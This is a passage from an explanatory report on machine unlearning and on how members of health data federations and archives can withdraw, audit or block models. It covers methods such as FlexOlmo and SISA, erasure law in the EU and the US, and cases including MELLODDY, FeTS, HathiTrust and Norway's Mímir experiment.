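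The six earlier methods look as good as retraining when judged on all the departed site's data, but the model was still right on the most memorised images roughly twice as often as it should have been. In a hospital, the most memorised records are likely to belong to patients with unusual conditions. The comparison didn't include FedEraser.

The new method finds the weights that hardly change during training at the remaining sites, on the theory that these hold much of what the model memorised from the departed site. It resets those weights, then trains the model further at the remaining sites. This took about half as long as retraining.

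Data in real federations is less even than in this experiment. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) tested removal on realistically uneven data and found that it achieved only limited forgetting of the departing site's data and could reduce accuracy at sites that had not requested removal.

### Whether forgotten patients come back

Language models trained on doctors' notes are a harder case. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8,820 published, de-identified patient notes and on questions about them. They then used four common unlearning methods to remove the data of 5% to 25% of the patients.

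When the patients to remove were chosen at random, two methods kept the model useful but removed very little of the patients' information. A third stopped the model from answering questions about the removed patients, but also made it useless for everyone else, mostly by making it repeat words. A fourth did well on the main scores until 20% of the patients were removed, when it also made the model useless. With the first two methods, new questions could still draw out facts about patients whose data had supposedly been removed.

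Removing patients with the same disease worsened answers about others who had it. Those two methods' scores on questions about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect, as the cancer patients removed rose from 5% to 25% of all patients. Scores for patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. Davoudi and colleagues warn that a batch of deletion requests could therefore reduce the quality of care for patients who never made one. Their test used only one model and measured answers about patients' notes, not treatment decisions.

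Unlearned material can also return when a developer trains the model further. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several studies in which training a language model on new data restored facts it had unlearned, even though the new data contained none of them. One possible explanation is that unlearning hides facts without deleting them. This matters for a hospital that leaves a federation at round 50 of 100, because the other hospitals will keep training the same model.

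Some newer unlearning methods are harder to undo. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained several unlearned models on the removed text. Models treated with common methods recovered it quickly. A model treated with the paper's own method, DareU, recovered it more slowly, but still faster than a model that had never seen the text learned it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with a method called JensUn++ did not return after further training on the data the model was meant to keep. The tests covered three models with up to 9 billion parameters.

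These results are compatible because retraining on the removed text is a much harsher test than training on other data. A hospital that accepts an approximate method should at least ask the developer to repeat the removal tests after each later round of training.

### Modules that can be switched off

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, designed its language model FlexOlmo so that data could be removed after training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe in *FlexOlmo* how data owners can each train a separate module on their own machines and contribute it without sharing the data.

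All the owners begin with the same model, trained on public text. Each owner copies part of every layer and trains only that copy, called an expert, on its private data, while the public parts stay fixed. This teaches every expert to work with the public model, so the experts can also work together, although their owners never train them jointly. A small component called a router then decides how much weight to give each expert for each token:

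$$y = \sum_{i} p_i\, M_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to a layer, $M_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output and $p_i$ is its share. Suppose the public expert has a share of 0.5, hospital A's expert 0.3 and hospital B's 0.2. If hospital A leaves, the operator deletes its expert and its entry in the router. The remaining shares grow in proportion, to about 0.71 for the public expert and 0.29 for hospital B's, without any retraining.

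Shi and colleagues tested the design with public text and seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The full model scored an average of 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller version with four experts scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced accuracy slightly.

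Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its performance on other tasks. Someone who runs the model can also exclude an expert for some users and keep it for others, so a hospital's expert could be available to its own doctors but not to the public.

Hospitals would face several difficulties with this design:

- **Size.** Each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens. The notes that Davoudi and colleagues used average 716 tokens, so this would take about 70 million notes, or fewer if the hospital used each one several times.
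- **Leakage.** The owner hands over weights, which can contain memorised text. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a separate model trained on them, 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 0.1% from a model that had never seen them. They recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.
- **The router.** *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router starts from an average of the owner's private documents, in numerical form. The fewer documents there are, the more this average reveals about each one.
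- **Individual patients.** Removing one patient still means retraining the hospital's expert.

As an optional final step, the developer can also adjust the router using public documents that resemble each owner's data. To remove every trace of a hospital that leaves after this step, the developer would have to repeat it without the documents that resemble that hospital's data.

The hospital also doesn't control whether its expert is switched off, because the expert has to run inside the combined model, usually on the developer's machines. FlexOlmo makes it easy for a willing developer to remove a hospital's data, but it doesn't prevent an unwilling one from keeping it.

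| Method | If one patient leaves | If a whole hospital leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the hospitals train again | The remaining hospitals train again | The full cost of training |
| SISA, with one shard per hospital | That hospital retrains its own model | The developer drops that hospital's model | Each model learns from one hospital |
| FedEraser | It isn't designed for this | The remaining hospitals repeat a shortened training | The server keeps every hospital's updates |
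| FlexOlmo | That hospital retrains its expert | The operator deletes that hospital's expert | Each hospital needs a great deal of text |

### Removing a behaviour

None of these methods reliably removes a skill, because a model can usually learn the same skill from other data. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model retrained without the departed site's images still classified 81% of them correctly. FlexOlmo's public model had no news articles in its training data, yet it scored 76.0 for writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

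If a hospital leaves a federation because it dislikes what the model does, the model will probably keep doing it. If the model misses tumours in younger women, removing the hospital's records may even make it miss more, because it will have fewer examples to learn from. To fix this, the developer needs to add data or correct labels, then test the result.

Removal does help when the behaviour comes from particular records. If one hospital mislabelled its scans, retraining without them should remove the errors they caused. Retraining without a patient's note should also stop the model from repeating it, unless the same text appears elsewhere in the data.

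A change in behaviour is also easier to check than the removal of data, because the hospital can rerun its acceptance test.

### Proving that data is gone

A hospital can't tell from a model's weights whether its data was used, because different data can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer could exploit this to claim it had removed data when it hadn't.

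In the earlier example, the two patients' records were (3, 5) and (1, 1), which average to (2, 3). Two other patients with records (2, 2) and (2, 4) have the same average, and if their error signals are also the same, they produce exactly the same update. When the first patient withdraws, the developer could leave the model unchanged and replace the first pair with the second pair in the training log. An auditor who repeated that training step would get the same update.

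Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that neither the weights nor a log supplied by the developer can prove that data was not used. An outsider has to check the removal process itself.

Forging is harder with real models, which have far more weights to match. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forged steps with the small rounding differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a calculation. The forging errors were often many times larger, so a careful auditor could detect them. The researchers tested only existing attacks and called for more research into better ones.

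Keeping the logs on the custodian's own machines makes forging them much harder still. In a secure research environment, the custodian can record which patients' data enters each step during training, so the developer can't rewrite the log after a patient withdraws. The custodian may also still have the original hardware and software, and could then repeat a step exactly and reject any difference at all. For the repeat to be exact, the custodian has to stop the software from choosing the fastest calculation method anew each time, because that choice can change the rounding.

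The log also shows which versions of a model were trained on a patient's record, and so which ones the developer has to retrain or delete. In a federation, each hospital can log only the use of its own records and has to rely on the other hospitals to log the use of theirs.

If the developer retrains on its own machines, the hospital could ask for a cryptographic proof. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes one designed to resist forging. A publicly checkable random process chooses the records for each training step, so the trainer can't pick convenient substitutes for the removed data. The trainer must also show how closely each record's update resembles that of the removed data, so an auditor can investigate suspicious matches. As with other proofs of training, the computation required is likely to be the main obstacle for large models.

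A hospital can also try a membership inference attack on the new model, using the records it asked the developer to remove. A successful attack is good evidence that the removal failed, but an unsuccessful one is only weak evidence that it worked.

### Erasure and opt-out rights in Europe

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on or when it used the data unlawfully. But hospitals often have a legal basis for research other than consent, and the right doesn't apply where erasing the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

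Whether the right applies to the model depends on whether its weights count as personal data. If they do, a patient may be able to demand unlearning or deletion. Otherwise, the patient can have the record erased but not its influence on the model. Data protection authorities have wider powers when a developer trained a model unlawfully. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, they can order the developer to delete the model itself.

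The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025) confirm that people keep their GDPR rights under the new system. Article 71 adds a right to opt out of secondary use, which includes training models. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later opt back in. Member states may allow some public bodies to use the data anyway for important public purposes.

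The opt-out applies only to permits that the access body grants afterwards. If the body grants a developer a ten-year permit in May 2030 and a patient opts out in June, the developer may keep using that patient's record until 2040. The article doesn't require anyone to remove the record's influence from a model, even if the developer hasn't started training when the patient opts out.

These rights belong to patients, so a hospital that regrets joining a federation can't use them to remove its whole data set. It needs a contract that requires the developer to retrain the model or delete the hospital's part of it.

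### American orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models that they built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the technical problems of unlearning because the company deletes the whole model.

The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC required the deletion of any algorithms that came even partly from that data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models "developed in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to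 kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a model is a product of its data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of the benefit.

Two later cases involved health and retail companies:

- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that they had collected data from children through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. They had to delete the data and any models built with it.
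- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over facial recognition that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the models derived from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same.

Because of the words "in whole or in part", an order like Everalbum's would require the developer to delete the whole model even if a hospital's records were only 1% of the training data. This gives developers a strong reason to check where their data came from.

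But the FTC decides whether to pursue this remedy. A hospital can complain to the FTC but can't make it act, and the FTC needs evidence that the company broke the law. A hospital that lawfully contributed data and later changed its mind would have no case.

The FTC has also become less willing to use the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported in March that commissioner Mark Meador had counted deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained available. On the same day, according to Law360, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

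The FTC had already withdrawn a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. That order didn't concern improperly obtained training data, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as part of a wider shift towards removing barriers to AI. An American hospital that wants the right to have a model deleted would therefore do better to include that right in its contract than to rely on the FTC.

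## What members of health data federations could refuse

A hospital that can't easily remove its data from a finished model has good reason to agree on its powers before training starts. Federations have given their members very different powers. In MELLODDY, a project of ten drug companies, the members reviewed the platform's code and each kept part of the model for itself. In two large hospital studies, the members controlled their own records, but the finished models were published online, where no member could recall them. Almost all members could refuse to take part, but there appears to be no public account of a member blocking a model's release.

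### Ten drug companies with one model

The members of MELLODDY were competing companies whose data came from laboratory tests, not patients. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained models to predict whether a molecule is toxic or acts on a given target. The main data covered about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 tests. Patents did not yet protect most of these results, so the companies treated them as trade secrets. They would train shared models only if nobody else could see or work out their data.

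The model therefore had two parts. All ten companies trained the "trunk", which turns a molecule's structure into general features. Each company also trained its own "head", which turns those features into predictions for that company's tests. The head never left the company, so rivals could not use it to learn which tests the company ran.

The trunk's updates went through a server run by Owkin, an AI company. In ordinary secure aggregation, the server's operator can see the total of the updates. MELLODDY hid the total as well, by adding a secret number that only the drug companies knew. In the earlier example, two hospitals' updates of 5 and 3 gave a total of 8. If each hospital also adds a secret 10, the server receives 28, and only the hospitals know to subtract 20.

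Whoever runs the server usually holds the combined model. Here, Owkin ran the server but could not read the shared trunk, so it could not release it. Each company had a copy of the trunk, however, and only a contract could stop a company from passing it on.

The companies also had a say over the code. An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies approved the result. After that, at least three companies had to review every change for security problems before it went live. These are the clearest approval powers in any of the federations discussed here, and the companies did carry out the reviews. However, Oldenhof and colleagues describe no case in which a company rejected a change, and the reviews covered security, not the quality of the predictions.

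Leaving was harder, because a company's departure could expose its secrets. Each company could disconnect, since it ran its part of the system in its own cloud account, which only its own staff could enter. But if a rival found signs of a certain compound in the combined update, and those signs vanished when one company left, the compound probably belonged to that company. When the researchers ran such a test on a single company's update, it was right more than 90% of the time. The project therefore required all ten companies to stay connected throughout, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that allow members to join or leave only in groups.

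MELLODDY required all ten companies to stay, so it left out the part of secure aggregation that handles dropouts. If one company had disconnected mid-round, the random numbers hiding the updates would not have cancelled, and the total would have been useless. Any member could therefore have halted the training, but only for all ten at once.

The shared models were slightly better than the companies' own. When classifying molecules as active or inactive, they typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one, so a score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.616. All ten companies reported benefits and planned to use the models in their own research.

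### Two hospital studies that published their models

The EXAM study brought hospitals together much faster. In March 2020 a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, developed a model that uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a Covid-19 patient will need over the next one to three days. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports that 20 institutions then trained it further on 16,148 cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the shared model averaged over 0.92. Its score was on average 16% higher than that of a model trained at one site and tested on that site's own patients, and 38% higher when the models were tested on every site's patients.

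Each institution kept control of its data and received the shared model, which it could test before deciding whether to use it. Between August and October 2020, the team ran 140 experiments, or about three every two days. Twenty hospitals could hardly have sent each experiment to a committee at that pace, so their approvals probably covered the study as a whole.

By the end of October, the model was public on NGC, an online catalogue run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose staff had worked on the study. After that, a hospital that disliked the model could decline to use it but could not withdraw it. The hospitals may well have agreed to this in advance, since the aim was to help others during a pandemic.

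The team also tried having each site send only the largest 25% of its weight changes, to reveal less, and the model did about as well. A cautious hospital might ask for this, but it offers weak protection, because gradient inversion has worked on updates trimmed much further.

The FeTS study, led by the University of Pennsylvania, was larger. It used MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*). On patients that the sites had kept out of training, the final model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons remove.

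Sites sent their updates to a central server, and the organisers used the sites' test scores to look for bad data. They could correct a site's labelling errors during training if the errors were large enough to lower the overall score, but they found subtler errors only afterwards. Site 48's scores were far below the average, and a small sample of its scans turned out to have wrong labels. A member could use the same scores to check the model, because a low score at one hospital may also mean that the model doesn't suit its patients.

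To spare the sites some work, the organisers gathered 332 cases from hospitals that had not taken part in training into one central test set. On that set, the final model was not significantly better than an earlier version trained at only 35 sites. A single hospital that threatened to leave late in the study would therefore have had little influence on the result.

The team released the final model publicly, with the same consequence for members as in EXAM. The initiative has continued since then. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that six teams entered its 2024 challenge.

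### American cancer centres

EXAM and FeTS were each set up to build one model. The Cancer AI Alliance, the group of leading US cancer centres mentioned at the start, is a standing federation meant to train many. Its members are Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Technology companies support the Alliance with more than $40 million in funding, technology and expertise.

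The alliance announced its rules in general terms. Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries* (2024) promised "strict governance", with each centre keeping its own data. A month later, Fred Hutch's chief data officer, Jeff Leek, told staff that the partners were still working on the legal arrangements, according to the centre's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). The platform opened in October 2025 with data on more than a million patients. Dana-Farber announced a "unified technical, legal and governance structure", but its announcement did not explain what a single centre could refuse under that structure.

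The alliance began with eight pilots, two from each centre. In one, Clemens Grassberger of Fred Hutch wants to predict which patients need early radiation for cancer that has spread to their bones. According to Fred Hutch (2026), his team first develops the model on Fred Hutch's own data, then sends it to the other centres, which train it on data from about 70% of their patients and test it on the rest. Ethics boards must approve the research plans. MSK has representatives on a steering committee and expected to set up a full application process for its own researchers in 2026.

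Each centre therefore routinely gets a copy of the updated model and a test of it on its own patients. If the model does badly in New York, MSK can decline to use it. It is unclear whether MSK could also stop the other centres from releasing it. This may soon matter, because Eliezer Van Allen of Dana-Farber has spoken of sharing the models with research centres across the country.

The alliance is still at an early stage. At a conference in October 2025, it showed an early result, which was a graph comparing patients' survival on two drugs, not a trained model. In March 2026 Grassberger hoped to have a model running within a few months. The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care* reported in April that the alliance still had four centres and planned to add more.

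The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US cancer research agency, is building a separate network and has been more open about its unfinished rules. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, the agency and the participating centres have been working on a member agreement and a "transactional agreement", which will set out the network's rules and procedures. Bylaws on its committees are also in progress. NCI is already paying four centres to combine small add-ons that each centre has trained for MedGemma, a medical language model, to help match patients with clinical trials.

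Topaloglu's *Questions Answered* reports that eight groups have taken part so far and that the goal is to connect 74 cancer centres. A centre that joins now can still ask for a right to block a model's release, but one of the last to join will probably have to accept the agreement already in place.

### Hospitals that approve each visit

Some federations let each hospital decide which analyses may use its data. In the Personal Health Train, which began in the Netherlands, the analysis software is the "train" and each hospital is a "station" that decides which trains may enter. In an early project, eight institutions in five countries used it to train a simple statistical model on data from more than 14,000 patients to predict two-year survival after lung cancer treatment. The design allows each hospital to refuse any use of its own data, but this is not evidence that any hospital has done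 so.

Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform describes a similar rule. Its *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* gives the example of a researcher in Vancouver who wants to study breast cancer treatments with records from Montreal and Toronto. A central hub shows the researcher which data exists, using only details such as table names and record counts. To analyse the data, the researcher needs approval from each hospital through that hospital's own process. The platform was still in development in October 2026.

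If Toronto refused, the researcher could still train the model in Montreal. A hospital can therefore veto the use of its own data, but it can block the model only if the model needs that data. The automatic permission checks in FLA3 have the same limit, because they exclude a hospital from a round and let the others continue.

### When the result is a table

Hospitals shared analyses this way before they trained large models together, and the older networks give each site a more useful way to refuse. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an international network whose members store health records in the same format, so one program can run at every site. A researcher writes the program, each site that agrees to take part runs it, and staff can read the results before sending them back. DataSHIELD, a set of software tools, lets a researcher type commands from outside,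 while each site's server accepts only approved commands and blocks results that cover too few people.

Suppose a researcher asks how many patients had a stroke after taking each of two drugs, and the hospital's answers are 40 and 3. Staff can see that 3 is too small to release safely and withhold only that number. If the hospital instead trains a model with a million weights for 100 rounds, it sends out 100 million numbers, none of which is a count of patients. Staff can refuse to send an update, but they can't read it and remove the part that worries them.

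The Cancer AI Alliance has to handle both query answers and model weights. When researchers query its data, the platform gives no answer that covers fewer than five patients, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. That rule can't apply directly to weights, which would need other protections.

Withdrawal is also simpler with tables. Suppose three hospitals of equal size find that a drug raises the risk of bleeding by 10%, 12% and 20%. The average is 14%. If the third hospital withdraws, the researcher averages the other two and gets 11%, as if the third had never taken part. This works because each hospital calculated its result independently. Subtracting one hospital's updates from a federated model fails because those updates aren't independent of the others.

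A table also covers only the question the researcher asked. A hospital that approves a study of bleeding knows what the study will produce, apart from the figures. With a model, people the hospital never approved can later make predictions for patients the hospital never considered.

The two kinds of federation are starting to merge. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* (Manjah, Remacle and colleagues) presents software that trains models on records in OHDSI's format to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each hospital keeps its own version of the model and way of preparing the data. This gives a hospital more say over the model it uses, as the private heads did in MELLODDY, but no say over other hospitals' versions. The team had tested the software only on artificial patients and on one existing dataset split into parts, and was still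 working on a trial at real hospitals.

### Who decides for the group

A hospital's power in a federation depends partly on how the members make decisions. For *The governance of federated learning* (2025), Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy and looked at four working systems. They classify a federation by whether its members compete, whether it has a central server, and who owns the model. They found two types in use and expect others to appear.

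| Type | Who decides | Status | What a member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | One organisation | In use, for example in Google's phone keyboard | Take part or not, on that organisation's terms |
| Consortium | The members, under an agreement | In use, for example in FeTS | Vote or object, as far as the agreement allows |
| Joint venture | A new body that the members own | Expected | Use its rights as a part-owner |
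| Third party | A neutral body, such as a regulator | Expected | Appeal to that body |
| Decentralised organisation | The participants, through shared software rules | Speculative | Vote under those rules |

The last column follows from the way each type works and is not part of their classification.

Decision-making is thus central in the in-house type, shared in a consortium and distributed in a decentralised organisation. The way a federation makes decisions doesn't have to match its technology. Barbereau and colleagues list FeTS as decentralised, although Pati and colleagues describe a central server. MELLODDY and EXAM both had central servers, but MELLODDY's operator could not read the model, whereas EXAM's model ended up in a public catalogue. Swarm learning removes the permanent server, but its members still have to agree on who can expel a hospital or release a model.

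MELLODDY was a consortium of direct competitors, whereas Barbereau and colleagues associate consortia with members who already cooperate, and in-house systems with competition. They do allow that competitors may cooperate on a shared problem. MELLODDY's members seem to have won more protection than EXAM's hospitals because they were rivals, and no company would have joined on EXAM's terms.

They also warn that whoever starts a federation usually controls it and that whoever runs the server has considerable power. Both points favour the developer when a hospital joins an existing project.

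A member can share in a decision without being able to veto it. If ten members must all agree, each has a veto. If a majority is enough, an objecting member needs four others to block a decision with a tie. If any three approvals are enough, a member can't block a change that three others accept. MELLODDY seems to have used two of these rules, since all ten companies signed off on the original platform but later changes needed only three reviewers.

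A right to block release would most likely appear in the agreement on ownership. According to Barbereau and colleagues, such agreements in research partnerships usually cover who owns the model and can use it, how the partners register their rights and license the model, and what happens to those rights if the partnership ends. If the members own the model jointly and every owner must consent to a licence, each hospital has a legal veto over sales. A hospital would still need to go to court if another member ignored its veto.

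### Written powers and recorded refusals

The table shows how far the answers go for each federation. "Unclear" means that a power may exist in an agreement between the members.

| Federation | Who approved the jobs | Who got the final model | Could a member leave? | Could a member block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | All ten companies signed off the platform, and at least three reviewed each change | Each company, with its own private head | Yes, but leaving alone could expose its compounds | Yes for its own head; unclear for the trunk |
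| EXAM | A central team designed the experiments; local approvals unclear | Every site, then the public | Unclear | Not after publication; unclear before |
| FeTS | A central team ran the study; local approvals unclear | The public | Unclear | Not after publication; unclear before |
| Personal Health Train | Each hospital, for its own data | Depends on the project | Yes, by refusing further trains | Unclear |
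| Cancer AI Alliance | Ethics boards approve research plans; the steering committee's powers are unclear | Every centre gets a copy | Unclear | Unclear |
| OHDSI and DataSHIELD | Each site, for its own data | Usually there is no shared model | Yes, by declining further studies | Yes for its own results |

The members' written powers mostly concern their own data and the security of the code. Members are known to have used some of these powers. The drug companies reviewed the platform, and the EXAM hospitals trained the model without sending their records to a central store. There is much less evidence of members' power over the finished model. The pause of Foresight shows that a custodian can stop a model, but NHS England held the only copies and did not have to persuade any other members.

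The lack of recorded refusals doesn't prove that members were powerless. Scientific papers report how well a model works, while the contracts behind it often stay private. Papers also list the hospitals that took part, not those that declined, so the most common kind of refusal, declining to join, goes unrecorded. Members can also use their power before a project begins, without a vote. MELLODDY's private heads and hidden totals exist because the companies would not have joined without such protection. Flores and colleagues likewise believe that keeping the data local persuaded institutions to join EXAM when data rules might otherwise have held them back. In both cases, members' power to refuse to hand over a copy of their data shaped the whole project.

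Research on these questions is also sparse. A team from several Australian institutions reviewed 39 studies to develop a framework for governing federated learning in healthcare. Only seven specifically addressed that subject, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025). Most dealt with conventional machine learning, which the team had examined as a related technique. The seven are studies, so the figure doesn't show how many federations had rules.

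Another review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that 16 of 38 studies explicitly discussed governance. Of those 16, twelve covered rules for data privacy and nine mentioned ethical review, usually with little detail on how to carry it out. Researchers have thus paid most attention to protecting the records, where members' powers are also clearest.

NCI's member agreement could provide better evidence if the agency publishes it. Other hospitals could then see whether a member can leave with its data protected, whether one centre can block a release, and what happens to the model if the network closes.

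## Archives and states that keep data on their own machines

An archive or state agency that holds data alone can refuse a model without asking other members. But one of the clearest refusals on record came from newspapers that controlled none of the machines. Their objections stopped the National Library of Norway and two universities from publishing language models they had already trained. Copyright and their agreements with the library gave the newspapers this power, regardless of where the text was stored.

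### Books that researchers could compute on but not read

HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, holds more than 19 million digitised volumes, many of them still in copyright. Its Research Center, set up in 2011, let scholars analyse them by computer. The Center's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* (2017) allowed "non-consumptive" research, meaning running calculations on books without reading or displaying a substantial portion of any protected one. A portion is substantial if it could stand in for the book's expression, and facts taken from a book don't count as a substantial portion. A scholar could therefore measure how often novels mention lighthouses, but couldn't print out a chapter of a protected novel to read.

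Researchers worked in a locked virtual machine called a Data Capsule. In maintenance mode, according to Ohio University Libraries' *Data Capsules*, they could install software because the capsule had internet access, but it could not reach the books. The capsule could reach the books only in secure mode, which cut off the internet. Researchers put any results on a separate drive for the center's staff to review.

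The center also set conditions before the work began. The HathiTrust Research Center's *Data Capsule Terms of Use* required researchers to state their intended use and expected outputs, barred commercial work, and had researchers accept that the center might review what they did in the capsule. Under the center's *HTRC Policies*, only people at member institutions could request in-copyright books, and staff assessed each request and each collaborator.

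Exports had to be human-readable, such as plain text. One permitted export was a topic model, a simple trained model that lists words that tend to occur together. The policy gives an example that includes "strata", "beds" and "rocks", each with a numerical weight. A reviewer can see that the topic is geology and that nobody could rebuild a book from the list.

The policy does not mention the weights of neural networks. A researcher could write out a million weights as plain text, which would satisfy the wording of the rule, but the reviewer would learn nothing from reading them. The center could still refuse the export, because it reserved the right to refuse anything it judged noncompliant. For derived data, the test was whether, "to the best of the HTRC's knowledge", someone could easily process it to reconstruct a substantial portion of a book. A reviewer who never attacked the model might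 not know of a way to do so. Like the output checks on health data, the test does not cover whether the model works.

The center no longer has a rule on training in effect, because it discontinued its services on 30 September 2026. HathiTrust's *HTRC Transition FAQ* says that many member libraries had rarely used the services and that capsules were the only way to compute on the in-copyright books. HathiTrust's decision to stop funding the center therefore ended all projects that computed on those books at once, including any that reviewers had approved.

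In August 2026 HathiTrust received a five-year, $5 million grant for a replacement project called Transparent Books, which will supply text for non-commercial research, including "the creation of specialized language models". Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that represents authors who want their work read widely, is a partner and will lead on policy (Authors Alliance, 2026). The partners still have to write the principles for using the books, so it is undecided whether researchers could take a trained model away and who would check it.

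According to HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets*, approved researchers can download the text of public-domain books for non-commercial research. If HathiTrust later finds that a book is still in copyright, it tells them to delete it. This instruction does not cover a model already trained on that book.

### Measuring what protected text adds to a model

The National Library of Norway holds digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, mostly because publishers must deposit their work there. In late 2023, publishers' organisations demanded compensation if developers trained language models on this material. The culture ministry asked the library for evidence to base a payment scheme on. The rights holders agreed to the resulting experiment, Mímir, which de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) describe in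 *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

The team built two collections of text. The "base" collection had 40 billion words from websites, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code and books out of copyright. The "extended" collection added the protected books and newspapers, for a total of 82 billion words. The team trained two models with 7 billion parameters on each collection, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. All four models went through the same number of training steps.

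The team then further trained nine copies of the base model it had trained from scratch, each on a different part of the protected material, to see which kinds of text mattered. It also trained four more versions to follow instructions, for a total of 17 models. The team tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summarising and answering questions about Norway.

| Text added to the base collection | Average change in score |
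|---|---|
| All protected books and newspapers | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain. Fiction lowered the average, although it made the model's writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues want tests of creative writing before anyone concludes that novels are worthless for training.

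Other differences between the models complicate the comparison in the table. The extended collection had 42 billion more words than the base, but only about 26 billion of them were protected books and newspapers. Much of the rest was extra text in other languages, which the team added to keep the proportions steady. The models in the other rows were trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model they are compared with, so some of their gains may come from the longer training.

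The protected text also made very little difference to the models that started from Mistral 7B, and the team did not establish whether that difference was more than chance. Mistral 7B may already have learned enough from its much larger training set, or that set may have contained similar text. This result matters more than the first to most developers today, because they would start from an existing model.

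Mímir was not a strict case of compute-to-data. Training ran on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, on a smaller cluster, and on Google's processors. Google's processors trained the versions with all the books and with the newspapers, so the library must have allowed protected text onto computers it didn't own. It controlled the outcome by promising not to publish any model trained on the protected works.

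After the team shared the results, some rights holders went further and demanded a new reading of older agreements that had let the library share certain newspapers for language technology. Those newspapers were in the base collection, so the team could not publish even the base models, which it had intended to give away. It removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion words and a small part of the library's text, and trained new models that did about as well.

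### What Norwegian newspapers obtained

In December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which manages copying rights for Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) lets the library train language models on newspaper articles that are at least a year old and publish the results. In return, the library pays 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation. The agreement excludes photographs, magazines and the specialist press, as well as models built to deliver news.

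The contract gives publishers different powers at different times:

- **Before training**, a publisher can withdraw its articles. A later withdrawal applies only to future training.
- **While the library holds the text**, publishers can list articles to remove, and the library must delete them from its training collection every three months. It can't pass the collection to other companies without the publishers' permission.
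- **After release**, the library must watch for misuse of the models, warn offenders, and end their licence if they carry on. Publishers can also pursue breaches themselves.

Publishers own no part of the models and have no right to test one before the library releases it. If either side ends the contract, models already published stay published. Kopinor got payment and a say in the terms on which others use a finished model, but no veto over the model.

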